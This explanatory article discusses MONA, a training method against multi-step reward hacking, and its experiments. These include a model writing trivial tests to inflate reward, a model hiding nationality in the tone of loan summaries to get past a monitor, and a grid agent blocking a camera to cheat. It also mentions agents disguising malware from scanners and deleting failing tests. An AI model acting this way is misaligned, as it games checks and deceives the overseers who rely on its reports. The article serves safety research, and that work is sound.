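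MONA therefore doesn't depend on the rater detecting the hack. Adding a detector to ordinary training can make things worse. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent that is supposed to earn money and starts sending out malicious software. If a scanner catches the software and training penalises the agent, it may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. The researchers compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. Under MONA, compressing the code earns no extra reward unless the rater thinks compression is a good idea.

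### Three tests of MONA

In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model graded whether the tests were correct, but not how much they covered. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its measured reward rose, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA got a lower measured reward but wrote better programs. The model's starting behaviour was unusual because the researchers, to leave room for improvement, had told it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions.

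In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that used only the applicant's finances could average at most 0.4.

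The model trained in the ordinary way scored far above 0.4 without alerting the monitor. It had learned to describe the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and then to use that tone as a cue. When the researchers changed only the nationality, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made little difference.

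The team later found that in one run it had accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the results were almost the same. So the penalty may not have taught the model to hide its reasoning. The researchers suspect that earlier safety training had already made the model reluctant to mention nationality in a loan decision.

The last experiment used a four-by-four grid where an agent earns one point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. The designers want one box in the hole, but an agent can block the camera with a box and then push in two. The researchers varied the agent's horizon, the number of steps ahead it optimised. With accurate approval, a fully myopic agent pushed in one box, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon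 to push in a box at all. Even with large errors, they could find a horizon long enough for the agent to push in one box but too short for it to learn to block the camera.

These are small tests that the researchers designed to bring out multi-step hacking, and two of them have only two steps. But they isolate the effect of myopia well, because in the two language-model experiments the ordinary and MONA agents received the same rewards for each step.

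### A rater who sees too much

Hugh's forecasts might improve if he could see how things turned out. Farquhar and colleagues tried something like this with the loans. They had a frozen copy of the agent make the loan decision and used the result as approval for the summary, instead of asking a model to rate it. This resembles decoupled approval, since the agent in training isn't rewarded for its own later choices. But the agent quickly learned to encode the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary again, and the frozen copy responded to the tone.

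A rater can undo MONA's protection by learning too much about outcomes. Suppose Hugh asks a prediction market how well a summary will turn out. The traders might notice the coded nationality and correctly predict a profitable decision, and Hugh would then reward the code without knowing it was there. Farquhar and colleagues say that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the rater, not on what happens when the agent carries it out. In the safest version, Hugh judges whether the action would help him if he had to finish the job himself. They expect that he should often estimate the action's value assuming that Arthur continues instead, which lets Arthur use plans Hugh can understand but couldn't carry out.

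This limits how far designers can combine MONA with the informed rating. Hugh can have Arthur's evidence, extra time and a staff of researchers. But if he rewards Arthur for results he can't explain, he is back to ordinary reinforcement learning.

### What MONA costs and leaves unsolved

If Hugh's forecasts were perfect, a MONA agent would act as well as any agent can. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent will earn at least as much as an expert if Hugh forecasts what would happen were that expert to take over after the current step. The agent can therefore do better than an imitator, but it gives up plans whose value nobody can foresee. Their example is the 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Training with MONA would probably not produce such a move, because human raters would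 have marked it down.

In 2025 the researchers advised against using MONA on systems of the time, though they allowed for special cases where even a low rate of hidden failures would be unacceptable. They thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm, so the loss of performance wasn't justified. That judgement is worth reconsidering after the 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

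MONA trains the agent on the present rating of each step, so it doesn't prevent single-step hacks or correct mistakes in the ratings. In the programming experiment, the agent sometimes wrote a program that listed the expected answer to each test. This brought no advantage in the end, but only because the researchers had penalised long programs. OpenAI's robot hand could likewise learn to fool the evaluators in one movement, and Arthur could write a false report in one step. Hugh also rated deleting the old failing test 0.8, so MONA would train Arthur to delete it.

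Farquhar, Lindner and Shah argue in an online essay about the method that this is still progress. They assume that single actions are easier to evaluate than long plans, and that single-step hacks usually do less harm. Designers can help by choosing steps small enough for the rater to judge, although nobody knows how small that is for a system much more capable than people. A smaller step can also be harder to judge, as Hugh showed with the line in the test file.

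MONA also doesn't guarantee that the agent will avoid multi-step hacks. Each step of a hack might happen to look best to the rater. The agent might also have goals that didn't come from the reward, and take a step now that commits it to pursuing them later. MONA doesn't reward such behaviour, but another part of the agent's training might have produced it.

### MONA with a learned rater

In the grid experiments, approval was computed from the ideal policy's value. A real system would need a learned substitute, and Heath (2026) tried one in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. He trained two simple models, one to predict how likely an action was to lead to the intended behaviour and the other how likely it was to lead to cheating. The approval the agent received was the difference between the two predictions.

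| Training | Blocked the camera and cheated | Did the job as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best run with learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The figures in the top two rows come from data that the original team released, so they are not an independent replication. The agent trained with the learned rater never cheated, but it seldom did anything useful. Heath trained this agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most versions only once. He acknowledges that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. Longer training might have made it competent, or taught it to exploit the learned rater's mistakes.

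### Debating each step

Farquhar and colleagues recommend combining MONA with methods that improve the rater's judgement. A reader of the online essay imagined doing this for an agent that uses a computer. Two models would argue for and against each action, a third would judge the debate, and the agent would be rewarded according to the verdict. The reader worried that the agent would learn actions that impressed the judge but accomplished nothing.

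Shah didn't expect this from an agent of modest ability. If the agent is booking a table at a restaurant and the rater carelessly approves a click on "Menu", the rater can approve going back at the next step. The agent would be inefficient but still useful. He also suggested letting the rater see the immediate result of each action, which should prevent many such mistakes. The rater still wouldn't see how the whole job turned out.

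Another reader proposed keeping a person in the debate. The person sees a problem, the reasoning so far and two possible next steps. Two debaters argue about which step is better until the person is convinced. A debater might point out that a step only repeats something from much earlier, or that it is irrelevant and may contain a hidden message. The person is supposed to prefer several steps that make sense over one leap that doesn't, even if the leap is correct. Developers then train a judge to imitate the person's decisions and train the debaters to convince the judge.

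That rule would help Hugh with the double refund. If Arthur proposed deleting the old test, an opposing debater could earn a point by asking what the test had been checking. The rule would also slow Arthur down. The debate would fail if both debaters had the same blind spot, or if copies of one model learned to cooperate. The reader thought the person's decisions would remain reliable for agents below superhuman ability, at least while their reasoning stayed under about a million tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Beyond that, the person might become too confused for her verdicts to mean much. The reader still expected her to be easier to fool about the result of several weeks' work than about a single step.
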